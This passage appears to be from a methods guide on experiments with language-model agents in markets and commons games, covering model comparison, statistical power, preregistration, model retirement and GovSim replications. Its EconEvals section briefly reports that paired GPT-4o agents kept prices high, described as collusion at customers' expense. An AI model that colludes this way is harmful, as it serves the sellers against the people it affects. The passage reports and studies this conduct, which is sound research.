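Models may also differ in whether they recognize the experiment. Saxena and colleagues showed each model the instructions and asked where they came from. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash identified the 2008 study on which the markets are based, but the smaller models did not. Researchers can test for this knowledge and report it, though they can't remove it.

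### Identical or recommended settings?

Researchers can use identical settings to test what happens when a company replaces one model with another and changes nothing else. To learn how models behave in ordinary use, it makes more sense to use the settings each developer recommends.

The same settings can have different effects on different models. At a temperature of 1, one model may give nearly the same answer every time while another's answers vary a lot. Each developer also defines "medium" reasoning effort in its own way, so it may mean a few hundred tokens for one model and several thousand for another.

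Tuning can also change which model does best. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) repeated nine business experiments with language models, including one on how much stock to order. They adjusted the temperature and the rules that exclude improbable tokens to bring the spread of answers closer to people's. Some smaller or open models then matched or beat larger commercial ones. A researcher who tunes one model should give the others the same number of tuning attempts, then compare them all on data not used for tuning.

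If the budget allows, a smaller second experiment can use the other kind of settings. If the models rank differently in the two experiments, the ranking depends on the settings as well as the models.

### Why one version can't represent a family

A comparison of one GPT version with one Gemini version measures the difference between the families plus the difference between those particular versions. More runs make the estimate of this total more precise but can't separate the two differences.

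Comparing one model from each family can be misleading, as a market experiment with two GPT versions shows. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 11 buyers and 11 sellers traded a good for five rounds. Each agent was told only its own limit price. In theory, six trades per round at $2.00 would realize all the possible gains from trade. Each model was run ten times at its default settings. Averaged over the rounds, agents using GPT-5.4 realized 53 percent of the possible gains, compared with 70 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 87 percent for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

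Gemini would have won by 17 points if the study had compared it only with GPT-5.4, but lost by 17 if the study had compared it only with GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4's agents usually improved their offers by one cent at a time and waited for buyers' and sellers' prices to meet. As a result, many rounds ended before they traded. Each round was limited to 300 turns, and a higher limit might have helped GPT-5.4 more than the other models.

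Saxena and colleagues tested enough model versions to check whether behaviour depends on the model family. They ran uniform populations, in which all six agents use the same model, for 50 periods. They made six runs with each OpenAI and Gemini model and 15 to 20 with each of the others. They counted a run as a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's fundamental value of 60, for at least three periods in a row.

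| Developer | Bubble in every run | Bubble in some runs | No bubbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3, o3-mini | | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B (40%) | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Ai2 | OLMO-Think | | OLMO-Instruct |
| Google | | | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma |
| DeepSeek | | | R1-Llama, R1-Qwen |

A researcher comparing one OpenAI model with one Alibaba model could choose from 15 pairs. The OpenAI model would look more prone to bubbles in four pairs, the Alibaba model would in six, and the two would tie in five. Across all 15 models, the developer accounts for 23 percent of the variance in bubble rates. Randomly shuffled developer names would account for 29 percent on average, so these results give no sign that families differ.

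Saxena and colleagues attribute bubbles to a combination of moderate ability and bold forecasting. The weakest models don't extrapolate a rising price strongly enough to start a bubble, while the most capable tend to work out that the asset is worth 60. Two models from different developers may therefore behave more alike than two from the same developer.

To compare model families, a researcher has to test several versions from each and judge the difference between families against the variation within them. Suppose the average cooperation rates of versions within each family have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Even with unlimited runs of each version, the estimated difference between two families has a standard error of about 21 points with one version per family, and about 12 points with three.

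### When the ranking depends on the condition

The result of one run can be written as a sum:

result = overall average + model effect + condition effect + interaction + run effect.

The model effect is the difference between a model's average across all conditions and the overall average. The condition effect is likewise the difference between the average for a condition, such as a particular group size, across all models and the overall average. The interaction is the remaining difference specific to one model in one condition, and the run effect is random variation between repeated runs of the same model in the same condition.

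Suppose two models have these cooperation rates in the fishery:

| | 4 agents | 16 agents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Average | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |

Model A is 5 points more cooperative than another model on average. The interaction between model and group size adds 15 points to that lead with four agents and subtracts 15 with sixteen, so A leads by 20 points in the small groups and trails by 10 in the large ones. A ranking reverses whenever the interaction shifts the gap against the leading model by more than its average lead. Persona formats had this kind of interaction with model, changing some models' cooperation by over 70 points while barely affecting DeepSeek's.

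Detecting an interaction takes more runs than detecting a gap of the same size within one condition. The change in A's lead is the difference between two gaps, so its estimate has twice the variance of a single gap's. With a between-run standard deviation of 20 points, detecting this 30-point change takes 14 runs of each model in each condition, while detecting a 30-point gap in one condition takes 7 runs of each model.

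Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found large reversals. They asked each of three models to write strategies for three games and then turn them into computer programs. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. In the public goods game, the players' contributions are doubled and shared equally. In their version of the collective-risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute. In the common-pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows.

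The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, users played in groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more. The table shows the average share of users with each model after 2,000 generations, combining both attitudes.

| Game and group size | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
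| Public goods, 4 | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Public goods, 64 | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 37% | 17% | 47% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 6% | 7% | 87% |
| Common pool, 4 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| Common pool, 64 | 47% | 19% | 35% |

GPT had the highest average share but came last in the small public goods game. Gemini dominated the common-pool game in groups of four but came last in groups of 64. In the larger groups of all three games, selfish strategies took over and the users achieved only 4 to 23 percent of the possible welfare.

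### A hundred runs of the same strategies

Willis and colleagues repeated each simulation 100 times, and the standard errors of the shares for each model and attitude are at most 2 percentage points. But every run drew from a fixed pool of programs that the models had already written. Each model had produced 512 programs per attitude and game, 9,216 in all.

The 100 runs therefore measure how much the results vary by chance, through how the simulation groups users and whom they copy. Even 10,000 runs wouldn't measure how the results would change if the models wrote a new set of strategies.

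The pool is large enough that a new one would probably have a similar average cooperation rate. The final shares may be less stable, since even a small difference in earnings can add up over 2,000 generations. Researchers could easily check this by splitting each set of 512 in half and running the simulation on each half. If GPT wins with one half and Claude with the other, the standard errors greatly understate the uncertainty in any claim about the models. Generating several new pools would be a stronger test, because it would repeat the step in which the models make their choices.

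### Four models and ten comparisons

Studies of four models often generalise to "LLMs" from only four observations. If the four models have average cooperation rates of 45, 60, 70 and 85 percent, their mean is 65 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 38 to 92.

Even that interval assumes the four models are a random sample of all models. But researchers usually choose popular or affordable models, and many models are trained on similar text or on one another's output. A small selection can also miss a behaviour. Five of the 15 models that Saxena and colleagues tested produced bubbles. A researcher who picked four of the 15 at random would have a 15 percent chance of picking none of those five, and might conclude that language models don't produce bubbles.

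Comparing every model with every other raises the risk of a false alarm. Five models form ten pairs. If the models don't differ and each test has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, ten independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 40 percent of the time. The tests share data, because each model appears in four pairs, so the actual risk is about 29 percent, which is still nearly six times the intended risk.

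The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 for each pair. In the earlier fishery example, this raises the number of runs needed per model from 63 to 107. Tukey's test, which is designed for comparing all pairs of averages, needs about 102.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the correction can make it impossible for a small study to find a significant difference. With five runs per model, the most extreme result is five survivals against five collapses, which gives a *p*-value of 0.008 and misses the stricter threshold. With six runs per model, the most extreme result gives a *p*-value of 0.002, which passes. A researcher who cares about only one pair of models can avoid the correction by naming that pair before the experiment.

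### Choosing a model to stand in for people

Picking the best of several models raises a similar problem, because the winner's lead may be partly luck. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open-weight models from four families with people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of the 625 agents played against its four neighbors on a grid. The prompts called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognize.

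The models cooperated at very different rates, and so did some modified versions of the same Llama model. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the remaining tests. Its match on that average partly reflects that choice, so the other measures are a fairer test.

Llama 4's agents varied less than people in how often they cooperated. On the grid, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.170 among people and 0.069 among agents. When the program reshuffled the neighbors every round, the figures were 0.209 and 0.047. They were nearly equal on an irregular network, at 0.158 and 0.148, perhaps because agents there had anywhere from 2 to 16 neighbors and so faced different situations. Qwen3-32B's agents also varied less than people.

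The agents also followed different rules from people when they reacted to their neighbors. Replacing a fifth of them with players that chose at random brought some measures closer to the human data but didn't remove this mismatch.

The main comparison uses only one run per network, but the researchers repeated the analysis of reactions to neighbors 20 times and found little variation. The mismatch in rules is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

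### Separating ability from tendency

When agents empty the lake, they may have miscalculated the sustainable catch, or they may have understood it and taken more anyway. A comparison of model families should distinguish these two explanations. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) measures ability with benchmarks, where a higher score is better, and tendency with "litmus tests", which have no right answer.

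In one litmus test, a model assigns workers to tasks for 30 periods. Giving the largest tasks to the most productive workers raises the company's revenue, while sharing them out equalizes pay. The model is told to pursue both goals but not how to weigh them. A score of 0 means the model pursued only equality, and 1 means it pursued only efficiency.

The researchers also asked each model to pursue one goal at a time. A model that can't do this may get a middling score through mistakes rather than by balancing the goals. They call the result a reliability score.

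| Model | Efficiency over equality | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.71 |

All three models faced the same 18 generated scenarios. GPT-4o favored equality significantly more than Claude, and both had shown they could pursue either equality or efficiency. Gemini's higher score is harder to interpret because it may have favored efficiency more strongly or been worse at equalizing pay.

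Another test had two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 periods, with 21 runs per model. GPT-4o kept prices further above the competitive level (a score of 0.71) than Claude did (0.42). High prices benefit the sellers at their customers' expense, so ranking the models by profit would treat collusion as a skill.

Which model performs better depends on the task. On the hardest purchasing problems, Gemini scored 35.5 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 9.0. On the hardest pricing problems, GPT-4o scored 46.7 and Gemini 39.1. Their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, were nearly the same, at 85.7 percent for GPT-4o and 85.9 percent for Gemini.

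### Uniform and mixed populations

Researchers can give every agent in a run the same model or combine several, as Emergence World did in its mixed town. The two designs suit different questions, and *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used both. Over 30 periods, its agents traded a stock worth 14 units. Each uniform market had 20 copies of one model, and there were apparently three such markets per model. Each of the three mixed markets had 24 agents, four from each of six models.

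The table shows how far prices were typically from 14 in each model's uniform markets and the average final wealth of its agents in mixed markets.

| Model | Distance from 14, uniform | Final wealth, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 680 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 671 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | 688 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | 690 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | 669 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | 674 |

The rank correlation between accurate pricing and wealth is only 0.2. Six models are too few to rule out a stronger relationship, but the market's rules give good reason not to expect one. Trades move cash and shares between agents without changing their total final wealth, which depends only on interest, dividends and the final payment of 14 per share. An agent that never traded would end with about 674 units on average, so the average in a uniform market is also about 674, regardless of the model or the prices.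 Only a mixed market can show which model profits from the others.

An agent's behaviour also depends on the other models in its market. In Saxena and colleagues' single-model markets, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini looked almost identical because both forecast prices at or near 60. When each joined five Qwen3-14B agents, which produce bubbles, both stopped forecasting prices near 60 and began to follow the trend. Gemini tried to predict what the other agents would forecast and earned 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Bubbles also rose and burst faster with Gemini in the market than with GPT-5 Mini.

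Mixing models can make the outcome less predictable. Saxena and colleagues combined six models that had each behaved consistently on their own. Two of the six had always produced bubbles. The mixed market had a bubble in 26 of 50 runs. Henning and colleagues saw a bubble in one of their three mixed markets, which is compatible with a true rate between 1 and 91 percent.

Results from one mixture of models may not apply to another. Six models can fill six places in 462 combinations, so researchers can rarely test them all. They can instead replace one agent at a time, as Saxena and colleagues did with the five Qwens, or vary the proportions in steps. They should also rotate the models through the roles and the speaking order.

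### Where the studies agree and clash

All these studies found that models differ too much for one to substitute for another. Several also found that copies of one model vary less than people do. Henning and colleagues saw this in trading strategies, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues saw it in most of their cooperation data.

Findings differ on whether language models stabilize markets. Henning and colleagues conclude that the models usually trade near the fundamental value, with only mild bubbles, while five of Saxena and colleagues' models drove prices to several times that value. The two studies share no model version, and their markets work differently. Henning and colleagues' traders needed cash to buy shares and could only offer prices within 20 percent of the last price. In Saxena and colleagues' market, agents only submitted forecasts, which moved the price directly. Running the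 same model versions in both markets would show how much of the disagreement comes from the market rules.

The two studies' results also conflict on whether more capable models produce better markets. The most capable models in Saxena and colleagues' study tended to keep prices near 60, but the smaller GPT model came closest to the efficient result in Struski and colleagues' auction. Holding out for a better price can help an individual trader but leave the group with too few trades.

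No consistent family character emerges from these experiments. Gemini is the clearest example because it appears in five of them.

| Study | Gemini version | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Henning and colleagues | 1.5 Pro | Priced the stock too low among its own copies, but came second of six in mixed markets |
| Fish and colleagues | 1.5 Pro | Least reliable of three models at pursuing a single goal |
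| Saxena and colleagues | 3 Flash | Forecast exactly 60 among its own copies, but followed the trend among Qwens |
| Struski and colleagues | 3.1 Pro | Accepted trades sooner than either GPT model |
| Willis and colleagues | 3.1 Flash Lite | Wrote the least cooperative strategies when asked to serve the group |

The two studies that tested the same releases agree most closely. Henning and colleagues described Gemini 1.5 Pro's trading as erratic, and Fish and colleagues gave it the lowest reliability score for assigning workers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well on both tasks. Although this covers only two tasks, it suggests that a version's performance in one experiment predicts its performance in another better than its family's reputation does.

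## What must be fixed in advance and published so that others can repeat the experiment?

Runs cost little, so researchers can try many models, prompts and outcome measures before choosing which experiment to report. If they publish only the version that worked, readers can't tell whether the result is dependable or lucky. Researchers can guard against this by committing to a plan before the main runs and releasing enough afterward for others to check the work.

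### Searching until a result appears

Piatti and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a full GovSim run cost about 30 cents with Claude 3 Haiku and $5 with GPT-4o. Suppose a researcher believes that an instruction makes agents cooperate, but it has no effect. Ten Haiku runs with the instruction and ten without cost about $6. For about $120, the researcher can run 20 versions of this comparison, each with a different prompt, temperature, exclusion rule or measure of cooperation. If the versions are independent and each has a 5 percent risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one gives a significant result is 64 percent.

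Researchers can bias a result without being dishonest. Rewriting a prompt after a disappointing result can feel like fixing the experiment, and researchers tend to stop rewriting once the result looks right. Vaccaro lists 31 opportunities for this kind of bias. Some are easy to overlook, such as giving one condition a larger token budget or retrying failed replies only when that helps produce the desired result.

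To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move toward a number mentioned beforehand. The experiment combined nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. A researcher could defend any of the resulting 2,430 specifications. Vaccaro scored each one on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

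A researcher could therefore pick three models from different families and report that all of them show human-like anchoring. This would look like a robustness check, but such agreement could be easy to find by searching. If each of the nine models showed human-like anchoring in a fifth of its specifications, independently of the others, at least three would show it by chance in about 70 of the 270 combinations of other settings they share. Vaccaro uses the experiment as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models really anchor.

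### What goes into the plan

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. It spread through psychology after a large project repeated published studies and reported in 2015 that 97 percent of the originals had statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the repeats did. Vaccaro proposes a version for experiments with AI agents.

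Researchers record the exact model versions, the sampling settings, the token and retry limits, and every prompt word for word. For a hosted model, they add the date of access. For an open-weight model, they add the checkpoint's hash (a fingerprint computed from the file) and any quantization, which compresses the model by storing its numbers less precisely.

Researchers should also disclose the pilot history, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. Trying fifteen prompts is legitimate, but readers should know about it because the researcher may have kept the one that gave the expected answer.

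Researchers register a plan that specifies the primary outcome, the statistical test, the threshold for a positive result, and how they will handle refusals and unreadable replies. If a language model will score the transcripts, they also register its version and prompt, and what they will do if it refuses or if evaluators disagree.

The number of primary outcomes can decide whether a result counts as significant. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents in a version of the GovSim fishery could write laws and vote on them. With plentiful fish, the share of runs that reached round twelve with nobody starving rose from 52.5 to 75.0 percent, with a *p*-value of 0.035 across forty matched pairs of runs. But Rehm tested two primary outcomes in three environments, and correcting for six tests raised the *p*-value to 0.21. The correction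 would have been unnecessary if a plan had named this comparison in advance as the only primary one, but choosing it after seeing all six results would not have justified skipping the correction.

Researchers separate confirmatory analyses, which test a hypothesis they stated beforehand, from exploratory ones, which look for new hypotheses. If they plan to test robustness across several models or prompts, they list every model and prompt and report every result. The audit card of Ye and colleagues can supply that list.

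### Objections to preregistration

Some researchers worry that fixed plans will slow exploration, since unplanned observation has produced many discoveries about language models. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore and report what they find if they label it as exploratory. The objection is also weaker here than in psychology because runs are cheap, and a researcher who notices something unexpected can register a follow-up and test it on new runs within days, without recruiting volunteers.

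Horton and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from low costs. In a passage that Vaccaro quotes from their 2023 draft, they wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Anyone who doubts a result can run it again. New runs of the same configuration will usually expose a result that was due to luck, but they won't expose one that depends on a selected prompt. If an effect appears under only one of twenty wordings, it will reappear whenever someone reruns that wording, and the published code won't include the other nineteen.

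The objection that nobody can police private runs is harder to answer. A researcher could finish the experiment, register the version that worked and then pretend to start. Vaccaro's template includes a declaration that data collection has not begun, which makes lying riskier but doesn't prevent it. Preregistration therefore protects better against self-deception than against fraud. A second team can add some protection against fraud by choosing new environment seeds and writing a few new prompts after registration, since the first team can't have selected those.

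Plans can also become outdated, because a developer may withdraw the model before the runs are finished. To prepare for this, a researcher might register a replacement version or a rule for analyzing only the completed runs. An outdated plan still shows which hypothesis the researcher held before seeing the data.

### A plan for a fishery with three models

The plan below is for the four-agent fishery. The pilot details are invented.

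| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the lake survive equally often with each of three models? |
| Models | claude-haiku-4-5-20251001; gpt-5.6-luna, with access dates because the name has none; Qwen3-235B, with the checkpoint's hash |
| Setup | Four copies of one model, 12 rounds, temperature 0.7, lowest reasoning setting; the prompts don't mention how many rounds there are |
| Prompts | Four wordings of the same rules, attached in full |
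| Pilot history | Six draft prompts, 24 runs, Qwen only; none of these runs count |
| Runs and seeds | 40 per model; environment seeds 1 to 40, each used once with every model; ten seeds for each wording |
| Primary outcome | Whether the lake survives |
| Class rules | Survived: at least 5 tons remain after the catches in all 12 rounds. Collapsed: fewer than 5 tons remain after any round. Technical fault: a reply is missing or unreadable after three attempts |
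| Exclusions | Repeat a faulty run once with the same seed; if it fails again, drop that seed for all three models and report how often this happened |
| Test | Exact McNemar test for each pair of models, threshold 0.0167; report each difference with a 95 percent interval |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 40 runs per model, with no comparison before then; if a model becomes unavailable, analyze the seeds that all three completed |
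| Secondary outcomes | Rounds survived, total catch, Gini coefficient |
| Exploratory analysis | Whether agents agreed on a rule, as judged by a named evaluator model with its prompt attached; two people check ten transcripts per model without knowing which model produced them |

The McNemar test uses only the seeds on which one model's lake survived and the other's collapsed, and checks whether these seeds split evenly between the two models. The significance threshold includes a Bonferroni correction for the three pairs of models.

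If sharing seeds gave no extra precision, this plan would detect a difference between two models with true survival rates of 70 and 30 percent about 85 percent of the time, but a difference between 60 and 40 percent only about a fifth of the time. A null result would therefore not show that the models are equally good at preserving the lake. Based on Piatti and colleagues' estimate for five agents, the 120 runs would need at most about 82 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens.

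### What to release for each kind of repetition

Other researchers may want to reanalyze the original data, make new runs or rebuild the experiment from its description. Each takes different materials.

| Purpose | What to release |
|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Logs of every run, including pilots, faults and exclusions: full prompts, raw replies, the actions the program read from them, the state of the lake, dates and model identifiers; class labels and analysis code |
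| New runs | Working code, configuration files, versions of all software, environment seeds, exact model versions or weights |
| Rebuilding | Complete rules and formulas, every prompt, the order of events, who sees what and when, and how the program handles bad replies |

Released code doesn't always run. When Curvo and colleagues tried to use GovSim's repository, its dependencies were out of date and its setup files were broken. The original team fixed the files after Curvo and colleagues contacted them. Curvo and colleagues also found a bug in the original code for mixed populations. Running the released package once on a clean computer before publication would catch most setup problems.

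Written descriptions often leave out details that a second team needs. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) studied how well AI agents reproduce social science results from published papers, and traced the failures partly to the agents' errors and partly to underspecified papers. A description of the fishery that includes only "the agents then talk" leaves open who speaks first, how many turns they get and whether everyone hears every message.

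Many simulation studies don't release their prompts. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a preregistered audit of 576 studies, tested whether six recent models could identify what a study was about from its instructions. The published percentages imply that the auditors could test only 19 of the 28 studies of public goods and shared resources. The auditors also repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, and several of the reported group behaviors disappeared or reversed.

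Horton and colleagues released software that automatically reruns all their experiments and lets users substitute another model. This makes new runs easy, but directly checking the original result still requires the original model.

### When a hosted model is retired

Piatti and colleagues recorded exact identifiers for the seven closed models they tested, but most or all of those models are now unavailable. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, and Claude 3 Haiku on April 20, 2026, the last after 60 days' notice. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a blog's copy of the company's schedule, gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for all four GPT versions. After a shutdown, a model stops accepting requests through OpenAI's standard API.

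Once a model is retired, the logs are the only direct evidence for the old result, though retirement doesn't make that result wrong. If the researchers saved everything, others can still recalculate the outcomes and reclassify the transcripts, but they can't run the model again to narrow an interval or try a new prompt. One user on the OpenAI Developer Forum was looking for other people's archived outputs from a version of GPT-3.5.

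Claude 3 Opus is a partial exception, because Anthropic still offers it to paying subscribers of its chat service. But chat services usually add their own instructions and may not let users set the temperature, so GovSim's configuration would be hard to recreate there.

The suggested replacement for the GPT-4o version used in GovSim is gpt-5.6-sol. Running the fishery on it would show whether the finding extends to a newer model, but a different result would not show whether the original finding was wrong or the new model behaves differently. Newer models may also be more likely to recognize the experiment. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, recent models identified the purpose of a study 65 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for older models in a pilot, although the pilot covered fewer papers.

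A team can prepare for model retirements by finishing all its runs within a short period and keeping some budget for extra runs when a developer announces one. In the example plan, the Claude model's guaranteed availability ended on October 15, 2026, so the developer could announce its retirement at any time.

Including an open-weight model gives others something they can still run years later, as long as someone keeps a copy of the file. Several difficulties remain:

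- **Versions:** Piatti and colleagues used compressed copies of the larger Llama and Qwen models. "Llama-3-70B" alone doesn't tell a second team which copy to download.
- **Cost:** Curvo and colleagues left out the two large Qwen models and Mixtral because they needed too much computing power.
- **Hosting:** DeepSeek-V3 has open weights, but it was too big for the team's hardware, so they used DeepSeek's paid service and lost control of the server.
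- **Numerical differences:** Different chips and software can still produce different text from the same file.

### Which GovSim findings held up?

At least three teams have repeated GovSim. Curvo and colleagues checked its claims that only the largest models can keep the resource going and that agents do better with a "universalization" prompt, based on the moral question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. This prompt is the warning that kept GPT-3.5's agents from emptying their lake.

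With about 70 hours of computing time, the replication covered only the fishery, using eight of the original models and three runs per setup. It excluded the Claude models because of their price. The table shows the average number of months the lake survived, out of twelve.

| Model | Basic, original | Basic, repeat | With warning, original | With warning, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
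| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | Not reported | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Curvo and colleagues concluded that both claims held. Their results for the basic fishery closely match the original study's, but agreement was also easiest to find in that scenario. In the original study, GPT-4-turbo's groups survived all five runs in the fishery, none of five in a shared pasture and one of five in a pollution scenario. The repeat didn't test the pasture or pollution scenarios, where large models often failed.

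The claim about size also depends on how the prompt describes the resource. Curvo and colleagues wrote a mathematically equivalent version in which housemates must remove trash before it piles up. Five models that had emptied the lake within two months, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, lasted all twelve months in the trash version.

Newer small models weaken the claim further. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs could sustain the resource. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis et al., 2025) largely reproduced the original result on model size, but also found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Size mattered among the models of early 2024, but cooperation does not require a large model.

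The warning improved survival in all three repeats. Silverio et al. compared different kinds of prompts and attribute most of the improvement to the numerical limit in the warning, so its moral content, the original explanation, was probably not the cause.

Some of the other measures don't match between the two studies. If a lake of 100 tons collapses in the first month, five agents can catch at most 20 tons each on average, the figure Piatti and colleagues reported. Curvo and colleagues reported average catches of 27 to 33 tons for four models whose lakes collapsed that early. The two teams probably calculated the catch differently, so their totals are not comparable, but this wouldn't affect how long the lakes lasted.

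### How to judge a replication

Researchers often count a replication as successful if it is statistically significant when the original was. Zhang and colleagues used a rule of this kind, with a threshold of 0.01, when they repeated nine business experiments with language models. The smallest Qwen model matched three of the nine original test results, and the largest matched seven. A weakness of this rule is that significance depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the effect.

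Suppose an original study finds that an instruction raises cooperation by 20 percentage points, and two teams repeat it.

| Study | Effect, in points | Standard error | *p*-value | Significant at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 7 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Small repeat | 20 | 12 | 0.10 | No |
| Large repeat | 3 | 1 | 0.003 | Yes |

If success meant matching the original's statistical significance, the small repeat would fail even though its effect was exactly the same, and the large repeat would succeed even though its effect was less than a sixth of the original.

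Estimating the difference between the two effects is more informative. The standard error of that difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For the small repeat, the difference is 0 points, with a 95 percent interval of −27 to 27, so the result is compatible with the original but too imprecise to confirm it. For the large repeat, the difference is −17 points, with an interval of −31 to −3. The instruction still has an effect, but it is smaller than the original estimate.

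Researchers should decide beforehand the largest difference between the original and the repeat that they will count as agreement. If that margin is 10 points, the whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie between −10 and 10. No repeat of this original could meet that standard, however many runs it used, because the original's standard error alone makes the interval extend about 14 points either side of the estimate.

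The same problem affects the GovSim results. With the warning, Llama-3-8B's lake survived in one of five original runs and all three repeat runs. The exact intervals for the survival rate are 1 to 72 percent and 29 to 100 percent. The *p*-value for the difference is 0.14, but with so few runs this is not evidence that the results agree. The true rate could be 50 percent in both studies, or the two setups could behave very differently.
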